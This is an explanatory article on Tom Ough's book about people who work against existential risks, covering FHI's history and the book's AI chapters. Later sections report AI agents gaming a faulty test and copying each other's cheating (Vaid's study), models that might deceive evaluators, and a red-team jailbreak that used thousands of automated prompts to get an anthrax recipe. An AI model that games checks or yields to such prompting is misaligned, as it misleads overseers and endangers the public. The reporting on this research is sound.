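# Tom Ough's "The Anti-Catastrophe League" and His Reporting on People Who Work Against Existential Risk

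## Tom Ough, his book and the risks it covers

Tom Ough is a British journalist who writes about threats to humanity and the people who try to prevent them. Mudlark, an imprint of HarperCollins, published his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* in July 2025. Its fourteen chapters cover threats including asteroids, solar storms, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI), and end with ageing. Most chapters follow one or two people who have spent years working on a single threat. Three chapters are directly about AI, and a fourth covers it through a history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research institute that Nick Bostrom led from 2005 until it closed in April 2024.

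### A reporter with clients in the field

Ough read English at Oxford and then spent nearly seven years at *The Telegraph*, as a staff feature-writer and commissioning editor, according to the notes to London Futurists' *Real-life superheroes*, a podcast interview about the book. He met his subject early. In the mid-2010s he visited FHI for a newspaper article, and in the book's eighth chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), he makes fun of the "breathless young newspaper reporter" he was at the time. He left *The Telegraph* in 2022. The list of his freelance work at Prospect, a British monthly, consists mostly of profiles, and several of them read like sketches for the book: a woman preparing the UK for extreme risks, a piece on whether anyone can make AI safe, another on whether AI could make the next pandemic deadlier. (He also profiled a psychologist on how to train your boyfriend.)

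Ough has also worked in the field he writes about. His biography at Works in Progress, a magazine about technology and progress, lists four consulting clients. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government body that funds research too speculative for most grant-makers. Effective Giving advises wealthy donors on where their money will do the most good. Longview Philanthropy also advises large donors, with an emphasis on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The Swift Centre asks forecasters with good track records to put probabilities on questions of policy and world affairs.

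Effective Giving and Longview belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. EA supplies many of the people in the book and much of their funding. The Swift Centre is close to EA but not part of it, since effective altruists prize numerical forecasting but so do many other people. ARIA is a state agency, though it has paid for research on safe AI. We Can Be Weirdos' *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a podcast listing, also mentions research for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on innovation policy, and for Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on defences against pandemics.

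Ough's ties to the field are public. His publisher's biography advertises his work for an unnamed "philanthropic advice organisation" (either Effective Giving or Longview would fit the description) and calls him "embedded" in the field. These ties probably help to explain his access, but he has also worked for organisations with a stake in some of the remedies he describes. One of them, Blueprint Biosecurity, promotes far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air of occupied rooms. His chapter on engineered pandemics includes far-UVC among the defences. The idea may well be a good one, but he already had a connection to it when he wrote about it.

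After freelancing, Ough joined UnHerd, a London-based online opinion magazine, where his author page lists him as Senior Editor. He commissions essays there and sometimes writes them. He was still writing for the magazine in late 2026, by then mostly about AI. *Why is Britain blocking AI?* (2026), from October, is about a failed data-centre deal in Essex, and *The threat of AI apocalypse* (2026), from November, is about a run of computer outages in America. In *Analogue Andy doesn't get AI* (2026), from 2 December, he scolds the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for noticing the technology so late. The bylines don't include a job title, so it is unclear whether he still edits there.

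### Catastrophic, existential, and why the difference matters

People in this field distinguish global catastrophic risks from existential risks, which journalists tend to treat as the same thing. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill or badly harm people across the world, whether or not humanity survives. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

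Suppose a supervolcano erupts and its ash and sulphur dim the sun for several years, so that harvests fail and a billion people starve. That would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because the seven billion survivors could rebuild. An asteroid about ten kilometres across, the size of the one that killed off the dinosaurs, might leave nobody to rebuild. A world tyranny that no later generation could overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died when it was founded.

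*The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (2025), The Spectator's review of the book, blurs existential and catastrophic risk. It defines existential risk as extinction "or at least a very bad few decades for billions of people", but the second half of that definition describes a catastrophic risk. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician who has written on the subject, was too broad in a different way when he told the podcast Mindscape that existential risks would end humanity or "fundamentally alter" its trajectory, which writing and the steam engine also did. The formal definition requires permanence and loss, and Leigh's version includes neither.

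In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents all future generations from existing. Longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, grew out of this argument, and Ough names Parfit among the people it is indebted to. People who accept this view may spend more on reducing a small risk of extinction than on preventing a much more likely disaster from which humanity would recover. Those priorities will seem odd to people who don't accept longtermism.

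According to Ough, the early members of effective altruism took up Peter Singer's argument that a person who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child nearby should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. They looked for the most cost-effective charities, found them among those treating neglected diseases in poor countries, and pledged at least a tenth of their income. The movement turned towards the far future later, as technologies such as AI advanced.

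AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend without causing harm. The standard illustration, which Ough retells, is Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser". A factory owner asks a powerful AI system to increase the output of paperclips. The system can improve itself to meet that goal, and the goal has no limit, so the system converts first the Earth and then stretches of space into paperclip factories. It does this without malice, by following an instruction that leaves out nearly everything its owner cares about.

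### Fourteen chapters

The book opens with an interview with Andy Weber, an American diplomat who tracked down nuclear weapons material that Russia had lost control of after the Soviet collapse. An early blurb for the book described a broader task, that of a man charged with rounding up "all" of the USSR's biological and nuclear weapons. The order of the later chapters comes from the summary Ough posted in Tremlett and Ough's *AMA* (2025), an "ask me anything" session on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. That summary is the only source for the entries on the three AI chapters, 11 to 13.

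| Chapter | Threat | People | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asteroids | The NASA-led deflection team | Knocking an asteroid off course |
| 2 | Solar storms | John Kappenman | Sturdier power grids |
| 3 | Supervolcanoes | Anders Sandberg | Tampering with a volcano before it erupts |
| 4 | Nuclear war | Rose Gottemoeller | Arms-control treaties |
| 5 | Famine in a darkened world | David Denkenberger | Emergency foods, such as fungi |
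| 6 | Climate change | Andrew Song, Casey Handmer | Nuclear power, synthetic fuel, reflecting sunlight |
| 7 | Climate change | Two founding figures of the drilling firm Quaise | Deep geothermal power |
| 8 | Speculative risks, AI above all | Nick Bostrom and FHI | Research |
| 9 | An engineered pandemic | None named; an imagined outbreak | Far-UVC light, self-sterilising surfaces |
| 10 | Biological weapons | Diplomats | Diplomacy |
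| 11 | Misaligned AI | Lee Sharkey, Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris | Technical safety research |
| 12 | Ungoverned AI | Insiders from Downing Street and the AI Security Institute | AI governance |
| 13 | AI companies' conduct | Daniel Kokotajlo | Whistleblowing |
| 14 | Ageing | Longevity researchers | Slowing or stopping it |

A conclusion called "Existential Hope" follows. Ough declined to give its ending away on the forum.

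Some topics in the table, such as ageing and geothermal power, are not global catastrophic risks by the field's definition. Ageing kills most people in rich countries, but the deaths happen separately and no event triggers them. Geothermal power is an energy source, and it has its own chapter because Ough finds it "ravishingly exciting". The book's subject is broader than its title suggests, something like large problems that clever people are tackling in unusual ways.

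Chapter 2 shows how a typical chapter works. The person is John Kappenman, an American consultant who has spent his career on what the sun can do to power grids. The threat begins when the sun throws out a vast cloud of magnetised gas. If the cloud hits the Earth it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives stray currents through long-distance power lines. Those currents flow into the large transformers at the ends of the lines, which can overheat and fail. How bad it gets depends on the speed of the cloud, its magnetic strength and the direction of its field, as GiveWell's *Geomagnetic Storms* explains. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator close to effective altruism.)

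In March 1989 a geomagnetic storm shut down Québec's grid within minutes, damaged two major transformers and blacked out most of the province. Engineers restored 83 per cent of the power within nine hours. Kappenman fears a much larger storm. According to GiveWell's *Geomagnetic Storms* (2014), he thinks the worst storm in a century or two could destroy large transformers throughout the world, and replacements take many months to build. He told NASA (2013) that a severe storm could perhaps be the largest natural disaster the United States could face, and that his work had moved from studying the grid's weaknesses to engineering ways to remove them.

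Ough's summary calls this a "disputed" risk and Kappenman a "doubted prophet of doom". The dispute is largely about how far anyone can extrapolate from the 1989 storm. Its nine-hour blackout was a nuisance. A storm several times stronger might be a bigger nuisance, or it might cross a threshold beyond which hundreds of transformers burn out, and the historical record is too thin to show which. The best-known earlier storm, in 1859, struck when there was hardly any electrical equipment to damage. The two versions of GiveWell's review also give different estimates of its strength, about twice that of the 1989 storm in one and about three times in the other.

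The asteroid chapter has the same three parts but much firmer evidence. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid called Dimorphos and measurably changed its path. Dimorphos was harmless, and a large asteroid discovered late would be harder to deflect, but the test showed that the principle works. By contrast, nobody has defused a supervolcano. The first three chapters take much the same form, although their remedies range from a method that engineers have tried in space to one that exists mainly as a proposal.

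Placing natural disasters at the front of the book could also give a false idea of their urgency. According to The Spectator, Ough treats them as mostly a worry for our descendants because they are so rare. The reviewer calls this irrational, since one could strike tomorrow. That is true, but Ough's view doesn't depend on knowing when one will strike. An event that happens on average once in 100 million years has about a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any given century, including this one. The objection has more force for events that happen every 10,000 years or so, because they have roughly a one per cent chance per century, which is not negligible for something as serious as a volcanic winter.

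### Who is in the league?

The Anti-Catastrophe League is not a real organisation, though Ough's title suggests one. London Futurists introduced his subjects as "real-life superheroes". The Spectator called the league a "conceit" and remarked that it would be pleasing if its members shared a giant spaceship, like the Avengers. The name came out of a search for a marketable title. In the forum session, Ough said he had first wanted *The Doom Busters*, a pun on a 1950s war film, until his agent talked him out of it.

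The idea of a league implies that people who deflect asteroids, negotiate warhead limits and study the inner workings of AI models are doing one kind of work, though most of them have never met. The idea has some merit, since for all of them success means that nothing happens, and they depend on governments and donors who would rather think about something else. But the book's cast is a close-knit group with a number of outsiders around it. Sandberg, the guide to volcanoes in chapter 3, was one of FHI's first researchers and returns in chapter 8, and chapter 11 traces FHI's influence on early alignment research. Even Kappenman is linked to the group. He commented on the draft of *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid* (Roodman 2015), which reviewed the danger for GiveWell, whose offshoot Open Philanthropy was later FHI's biggest donor. Weber, Gottemoeller and NASA's engineers, by contrast,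 built their careers in or around the American government and would have done their jobs if effective altruism had never existed.

Profiles are good at showing how hard such work is on the people who do it. Ough asks Denkenberger about the psychological burden of planning for mass starvation, and he follows Gottemoeller from her school days during the Cuban Missile Crisis to her time leading the American team that negotiated the last nuclear arms treaty with Russia. He chose to write profiles deliberately, and he recommended "stories about unusual people whose place in the world is at stake" when asked how to write about EA ideas for outsiders.

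Ough introduces each threat through someone working against it, who usually believes in the remedy, so readers learn less about how the threats compare, who decides which of them get money, or what duller measures such as regulation might achieve. Carla Cremer, a former FHI scholar, told Ough that it is a mistake to sort existential risks into separate categories such as AI, disease and climate, because the same institutions and incentives increase the danger from all of them. That idea is hard to fit into a book with roughly one chapter per hazard, though Ough deserves credit for publishing it.

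Ough describes the book as "a work of journalism rather than activism", and says he had no particular goals in writing it beyond a general wish to live in a world safe from such disasters. He allows one exception, some "loose talk about how stupid it is" that Britain and others do not build more nuclear power stations, and chapter 6 does lament the neglect of nuclear power. There may be more advocacy than he allows. Publicity for his appearance on Visionary, another podcast, sums up his message as a call to take the threats seriously and support the people working on them, which is mild advocacy. Still, he reports as a journalist does. For the chapter on FHI he interviewed its critics as well as its friends, obtained a damaging resignation letter from the man who wrote it, and put detailed questions to the University of Oxford, which replied with the statement it had already issued.

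## The rise and closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, as Ough tells it

Ough first told FHI's story in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), an article for the magazine Asterisk, seven months after the institute closed. Chapter 8 of the book reuses most of the article and adds more comedy about the office and a much longer discussion of whether the institute did any good. Carla Cremer and Seth Baum, its two main critics, appear only in the book, as does a worry about Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI.

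Ough's account of FHI's quarrel with Oxford is slightly kinder to the institute in the book than in the article. The book omits his statement, near the top of the article, that insiders found FHI "needlessly difficult to deal with". It also omits the story of a SIM card that FHI bought for a guest and forgot to cancel, leaving the philosophy faculty with the bill, and Bostrom's wish that he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

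### A three-year project

Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher and a transhumanist, meaning that he hopes technology will radically improve human bodies and lifespans. He was at Oxford by 2003. Two years later James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who lived on a private island in Bermuda, gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift at the time, and a small part of it paid for FHI. According to institute legend, Martin sat next to Bostrom at a donors' dinner and developed a keen interest in his subject. Ough warns that he has this story only second-hand, since Bostrom can't remember which dinner was which and Martin died in 2013, but by the end of the chapter he states as fact that the two men sat together.

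The institute's share was tiny. In its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) puts that share at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and says FHI began with three paid researchers besides its director.

With so little money, Bostrom wanted generalists. He told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially", and for people willing to work on questions that had no settled method. His staff included Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist he knew from an online group of transhumanists called the Extropians; Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher who later helped to found effective altruism; and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology. Nobody had to teach, and the pressure to publish in journals fell over time. Bostrom compared his staff to jewels in need of a setting, and Ough ends the story with the jewels "scattered". According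 to FHI's less romantic final report, the institute hired people for two or three years at a time because it could not otherwise get rid of those who didn't fit. Sandberg guesses that about 30 per cent received an extension.

Ough clearly likes these people. He describes Bostrom working at night, thinking so hard that a bomb wouldn't disturb him, and drinking a smoothie of cabbage, cauliflower, carrot, lime and olive oil. When Bostrom and Sandberg were lodging with Derek Parfit, Sandberg looked out of the window one night and saw Bostrom duelling his future wife with foam swords. Sandberg stands around in a dripping raincoat because someone has started explaining an idea before he can reach his desk. Ough jokes less about Ord, whom a former assistant calls "the real deal" and who gives the eulogy at the pub when FHI closes. Ough also mentions a "breathless" reporter who compared the office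 to the School of Athens in the mid-2010s, and admits in a one-word footnote, "Me", that he was that reporter. The joke is also a useful disclosure, because the place had charmed him nearly a decade before he had to judge it.

At first FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it replaced everything else. *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that creating a machine far cleverer than people would probably be humanity's final act, for good or ill. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. FHI then attracted funding, including a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2018. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff.

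In the chapter's boldest claim about this period, Ough writes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback "after a period at FHI". His article had named only Leike. In this standard method for training language models, people compare pairs of a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on that prediction.

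Both men worked on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a founding paper of the method, but FHI's part looks small. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* records that FHI hired Leike that year and that he then moved to the AI company DeepMind, remaining an FHI research associate. 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018) gives the same two affiliations. Christiano's connection was looser. Introducing him on a podcast, Filan (2021) described a doctorate followed by a job at OpenAI, and mentioned FHI only as a research associateship. The idea was also not new, since the 2017 paper cites earlier research on learning from human preferences. FHI didn't claim the method even in the final report, which lists its alignment work at some length. Its connection to the method is respectable but much weaker than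 the chapter implies.

### The quarrel with Oxford

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI also outgrew the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

Ough finds fault with both Oxford and FHI. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. During the first wave of covid, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and found a donor willing to pay for its expansion, but university bureaucracy made the grant too hard to accept. FHI used Gmail when Oxford wanted Outlook, and its staff travelled without risk assessments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

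These examples make Oxford look worse, since losing a forecasting project in a pandemic matters more than using the wrong email program. In the final report, Sandberg is more evenly critical. He blames the faculty for a "gradual suffocation", but also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how people would react to its messages.

Ough explains the institute's impatience with Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", in which Bostrom argues that every delay in settling the universe prevents a vast number of happy lives. Ough suggests that anyone who accepts this will see inefficiency as a profound wrong, but he leaves out half the argument. In Sandberg's summary, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because a delay loses a little of the future and a catastrophe could lose all of it. Someone who accepts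 the whole argument could still resent paperwork that held up research on existential risk, but has less reason to object to slowness in general.

In late 2020 Oxford stopped FHI from hiring and from raising money. Staff thought the aim was to throttle their work. Ough says the hiring freeze shocked them, but he writes in a footnote that FHI had held a brainstorming session in 2019 on what might destroy it. Many participants suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

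Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. The letter is the best evidence in the chapter about Bostrom's management, because it comes from an admirer and predates the closure.

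Nobody from the faculty gives its side. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment. Several FHI staff say relations worsened after his appointment. The university sent only its existing statement. Every named person who discusses the quarrel in the chapter had worked at FHI. A few anonymous outsiders add impressions, including a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who accuses Oxford of having "a weird beef" with the movement.

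Ough therefore presents the faculty's motives mainly through guesses by people who had lost their jobs or their institute. For example, FHI staff suspected that the faculty had sabotaged a plan to move them to the physics department, which Ough labels as a suspicion. He is less careful about the Human-Centered AI Lab, which Oxford announced within four months of closing FHI. He assumes Oxford designed it as a replacement, and his only evidence is that its description sounds similar.

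### Bankman-Fried, the email and the end

After the worst of the pandemic, FHI moved into an office building shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes, and in the summer of 2022 FHI staff were among those who travelled to the Bahamas to join in. Ord was apparently one of the few who hesitated. Then Bankman-Fried's business collapsed and the fraud behind it came out. (Ough dates the collapse to October 2022, but it happened in November.) Ough says the scandal damaged FHI's reputation but, without a source inside the faculty, writes only that "one can imagine" how the faculty felt about it.

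The next scandal was over an email that Bostrom himself had sent to the Extropians in 1996, when he was 23, about offensive ways of speaking. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, as an example of a blunt statement that he liked and thought true, and used a racial slur to show how others would hear it. Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, found the email. Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish it, so he published it himself first, with an apology, in January 2023.

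Ough writes that Torres found the email "seventeen years later", which would have been 2013. The correct figure is about 26 years, as Bostrom wrote in *Apology for an Old Email* (2023). The article doesn't contain the mistake, so it must have been introduced during the rewriting.

Bostrom repudiated the email as "disgusting". He said that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise, and left the question to others. Some FHI staff disliked the apology, and one former colleague called it "insensitive". Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism. The chapter reports their accusation but omits the part of the apology that bears directly on it, in which Bostrom rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but supported wide parental choice over genetic screening,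 including for some kinds of enhancement.

The university suspended Bostrom during its investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. Ough heard that it also refused to discuss FHI's future with them, because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He has published extracts from the finding on his website, below the apology.

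Ough describes a wonderful scene from March 2024, in which a university IT worker interrupts Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, at his desk to tell him that FHI is closing and that he will have to return his computer. But the news can't have been a complete surprise, because Sandberg reports that the faculty had announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. Ough leaves this out of both his versions. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

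According to Bostrom, Oxford's reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and it told him the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him. Sandberg unintentionally supports the official reason somewhat when he says that much of the 2018 grant went unspent partly because the faculty had limited capacity to handle hiring. FHI could perhaps have left Oxford, as its AI governance team did in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. That team did well as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, but the rest of the staff valued their connection with Oxford and stayed.

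### Did FHI do more good than harm?

Ough argues that FHI did good because, without it, the world would have had even less talent and expertise and would have been slower to recognise the threat of rogue or misused AI. He thinks others would still have invented AI governance, the laws, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI, and would eventually have asked whether AI systems might have feelings. He therefore credits FHI with making AI safety and existential risk serious subjects. His evidence is what the institute left behind, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and dozens of former staff in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

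This fairly modest claim is persuasive. FHI was the only institute of its kind when it opened, and people it trained now do much of the work. In the final report, however, Sandberg points out that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that outside associates did much of the work of building the fields.

Ough then raises the difficulty that Altman and other chief executives might have been less aware of AI's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Altman praised *Superintelligence* in February 2015 and co-founded OpenAI that December. The timing doesn't prove much, because some people were already trying to build powerful AI before the book came out. Demis Hassabis, for instance, had co-founded DeepMind by 2011, when he spoke at an FHI conference.

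The worry still weakens the verdict, because the same reasoning applies to harm. If FHI deserves credit for bringing AI governance forward by a few years, it may also deserve some blame for hastening the AI race that made governance urgent. Ough counts the presence of former FHI staff at the leading AI companies as a success, but a reader who thinks those companies are the main danger might count it as a harm. Nobody knows how to measure either effect. Bostrom told Ough that it was "too early to tell" whether FHI had been good or bad, which seems about right.

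Cremer told Ough that much of the research was "of low quality" and might even have made global risk harder to understand and deal with. The chapter gives no example of a bad paper, but her case is clearer in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). *Democratising Risk* argues that the field's founding papers, many of them Bostrom's, build a particular set of values into the definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's original definition, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They also warn of "response risk", the danger that the field will recommend measures that do more harm than good.

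In the chapter, Cremer mainly objects to treating each threat separately. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes new diseases more likely because a few people take the profits while everyone bears the risk. The field has tended to promote better protective equipment instead of tackling the cause. FHI usually replies that looking at underlying causes is valid but unlikely to produce immediate results, especially for a small institution.

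That is a sensible answer to how 40 people should spend their time, but it doesn't answer the objection about values or the charge that some of the research did harm. The 2019 brainstorming session offers Cremer a little support on quality. Ten votes went to the worry that too much FHI research ended up in private documents, where outsiders couldn't use or check it.

### One runaway system or many?

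Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, is friendlier. He credits FHI and Bostrom with backing up their fame with serious research, but he thinks their best-known picture of AI is outdated. That picture, the paperclip maximiser, is of a single system that pursues one goal and grows too powerful to stop. Baum told Ough that AI now seems to be heading towards many systems instead. He thought it "a little harsh" to call the older forecast a mistake, since meaningful AI did not exist when Bostrom made it, and he conceded that it might still turn out to be right.

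Drexler had already made a similar criticism at FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many tasks don't need a system with its own goals, and that companies would be more likely to build a range of AI services. Sandberg thinks Drexler anticipated much of what followed. Baum's objection therefore applies more to Bostrom's parable than to the institute as a whole.

By late 2026 many companies had such systems, and developers often ran them in teams, so Baum was right about their number. But the systems were also agents that could plan, use tools and act with little human direction, which gave them some of the independence that Drexler had hoped to do without. Large numbers of agents can also fail together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads among them, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

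Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to pass the faulty test. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. Of those who saw a teammate cheat and the system accept the result, 94 per cent cheated. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted in each one an agent that persistently cheated. In these networks, 44 per cent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

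None of these agents tried to take over anything. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, the share that cheated after three rounds fell from 30 to 12 per cent, and on a second problem no agent in the networks cheated. Behaviour also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although another team had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

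Still, the results weaken the hope that many systems will be safer than one, which depends on the systems making different mistakes and catching each other's. The agents in Vaid's networks were all copies of one OpenAI model, and seeing each other's work made many of them cheat. Like the paperclip maximiser, the agents met a target in a way that defeated its purpose. But they did so by breaking a clear rule against cheating, while the maximiser obeys an instruction that leaves too much out.

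## The book's chapters on AI safety and what reviewers made of them

Ough was reporting on attempts to make AI safe before the book came out. He profiled Marius Hobbhahn for Prospect just before the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Hobbhahn, a 27-year-old from Nuremberg who had won prizes as a student debater, ran Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation based in a shared office in Whitechapel.

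In the profile, Ough uses honesty as an example to explain alignment. He writes that an obvious way to make an AI system safe is to train it to tell the truth, but that the training may teach it to say what people want to hear. This is because people can only reward answers that look true to them. When the person marking an answer is mistaken, a model that agrees with them gets a better mark than one that corrects them.

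Apollo hoped to get round this partly through interpretability, research that tries to work out, in Hobbhahn's words, "what the hell is going on inside of AI". It also studied how models behave, which he compared to psychology. Doing both makes sense if the worry is deception, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass behavioural tests, but examining its inner workings might expose the deception.

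Hobbhahn wanted the summit to lead to strong, technically informed regulation that gave companies more reason to put safety before speed. He feared that everyone would shake hands, pose for photographs and go home. The result was somewhere in between. On 2 November the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute, with several countries and leading AI companies as partners. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that three years later the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

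The profile is admiring. Ough reports without teasing that Hobbhahn won't tell him how long he works, in case people with less stamina try to copy him. Ough also quotes nobody who doubts the danger. He calls the fear of catastrophe "an orthodox view" based on remarks by two chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. Both men ran companies building the technology, and AI researchers were much more divided than "orthodox" suggests.

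Ough's other AI profile for Prospect is about Jaime Yassif of NTI Bio, an American non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. She had warned in a co-written report that chatbots could spread knowledge of how to assemble dangerous germs, and that AI might later help people design new ones. Ough gives more space to remedies in this profile, and describes two that would also work against people who had never used a chatbot. Companies that sell DNA could screen their customers and orders, and his example is a Mr Kim who wants smallpox DNA sent to Pyongyang. Investigators with UN backing could establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and governments that expected an investigation might behave more responsibly.

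Yassif's worry about chatbots has since become much more concrete. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four experts at the British institute trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. It refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. It eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe, though a recipe is still a long way from a weapon.

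### Chapters 11 to 13

Ough's short summary is the main source on these three chapters, though reviewers add a little. In chapter 11, "The Race for Alignment", he follows the field from FHI's early influence to the work of Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Both specialise in mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to explain how a trained model works by examining its internal parts. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Researchers look for patterns in the numbers that seem to represent something recognisable, such as a city or a false statement. They then alter a pattern and check whether the model's answers change as they predicted.

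Ough also covers Buck Shlegeris's move from interpretability to AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would focus on partial methods that help with specific safety problems. The more ambitious version of interpretability in chapter 11 is therefore best read now as one side of an argument within the field.

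In Chapter 12, "Poking the Shoggoth", Ough tells the story of AI governance through insiders from Downing Street and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The title refers to a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. AI researchers jokingly use it to depict language models as something alien wearing a friendly mask.

The story begins in 2023, when Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met Sunak in Downing Street and told him how fast AI was advancing. Sunak recalled that the pace had surprised even them. By May 2026, according to The Star, the institute had about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. In April it was the only government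 body outside America to get access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in the world's computer networks.

Ough admires AISI. He has named it, along with ARIA and the vaccines taskforce, as a recent British project that succeeded because it stood outside the normal bureaucracy. The record gives him good grounds for this, but insiders are better placed to describe what an institution does than to judge whether it does enough. The Star lists some limits that admirers could easily overlook. AISI's researchers don't learn how companies train their best models, and they share much of their own research only with certain companies and government agencies. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) credit Britain with leading the coordination of AI safety efforts, and place its approach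 to regulation between European caution and American reluctance. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at FHI, so they are not complete outsiders either.

The autumn of 2026 showed how much AISI depends on goodwill. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. At the end of November its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, set out the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They told the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's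 ability to control it.

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also said he would seek an agreement on AI among the G20 countries in 2027.

Chapter 13, "Whistleblowers", includes an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though this put his shares in it at risk. He then co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes too fast for people to manage. De Zoete and Burnikell now say companies are already doing an early form of that process, although they don't endorse Kokotajlo's timetable or endings.

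California law has changed in favour of people like him. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers. It mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage those dangers, so an engineer who found a problem by chance might have less protection. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has so far relied on persuasion. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he urged companies to listen when their scientists "warn of serious dangers", but the measures announced alongside this did not include protection for them.

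### The reviews

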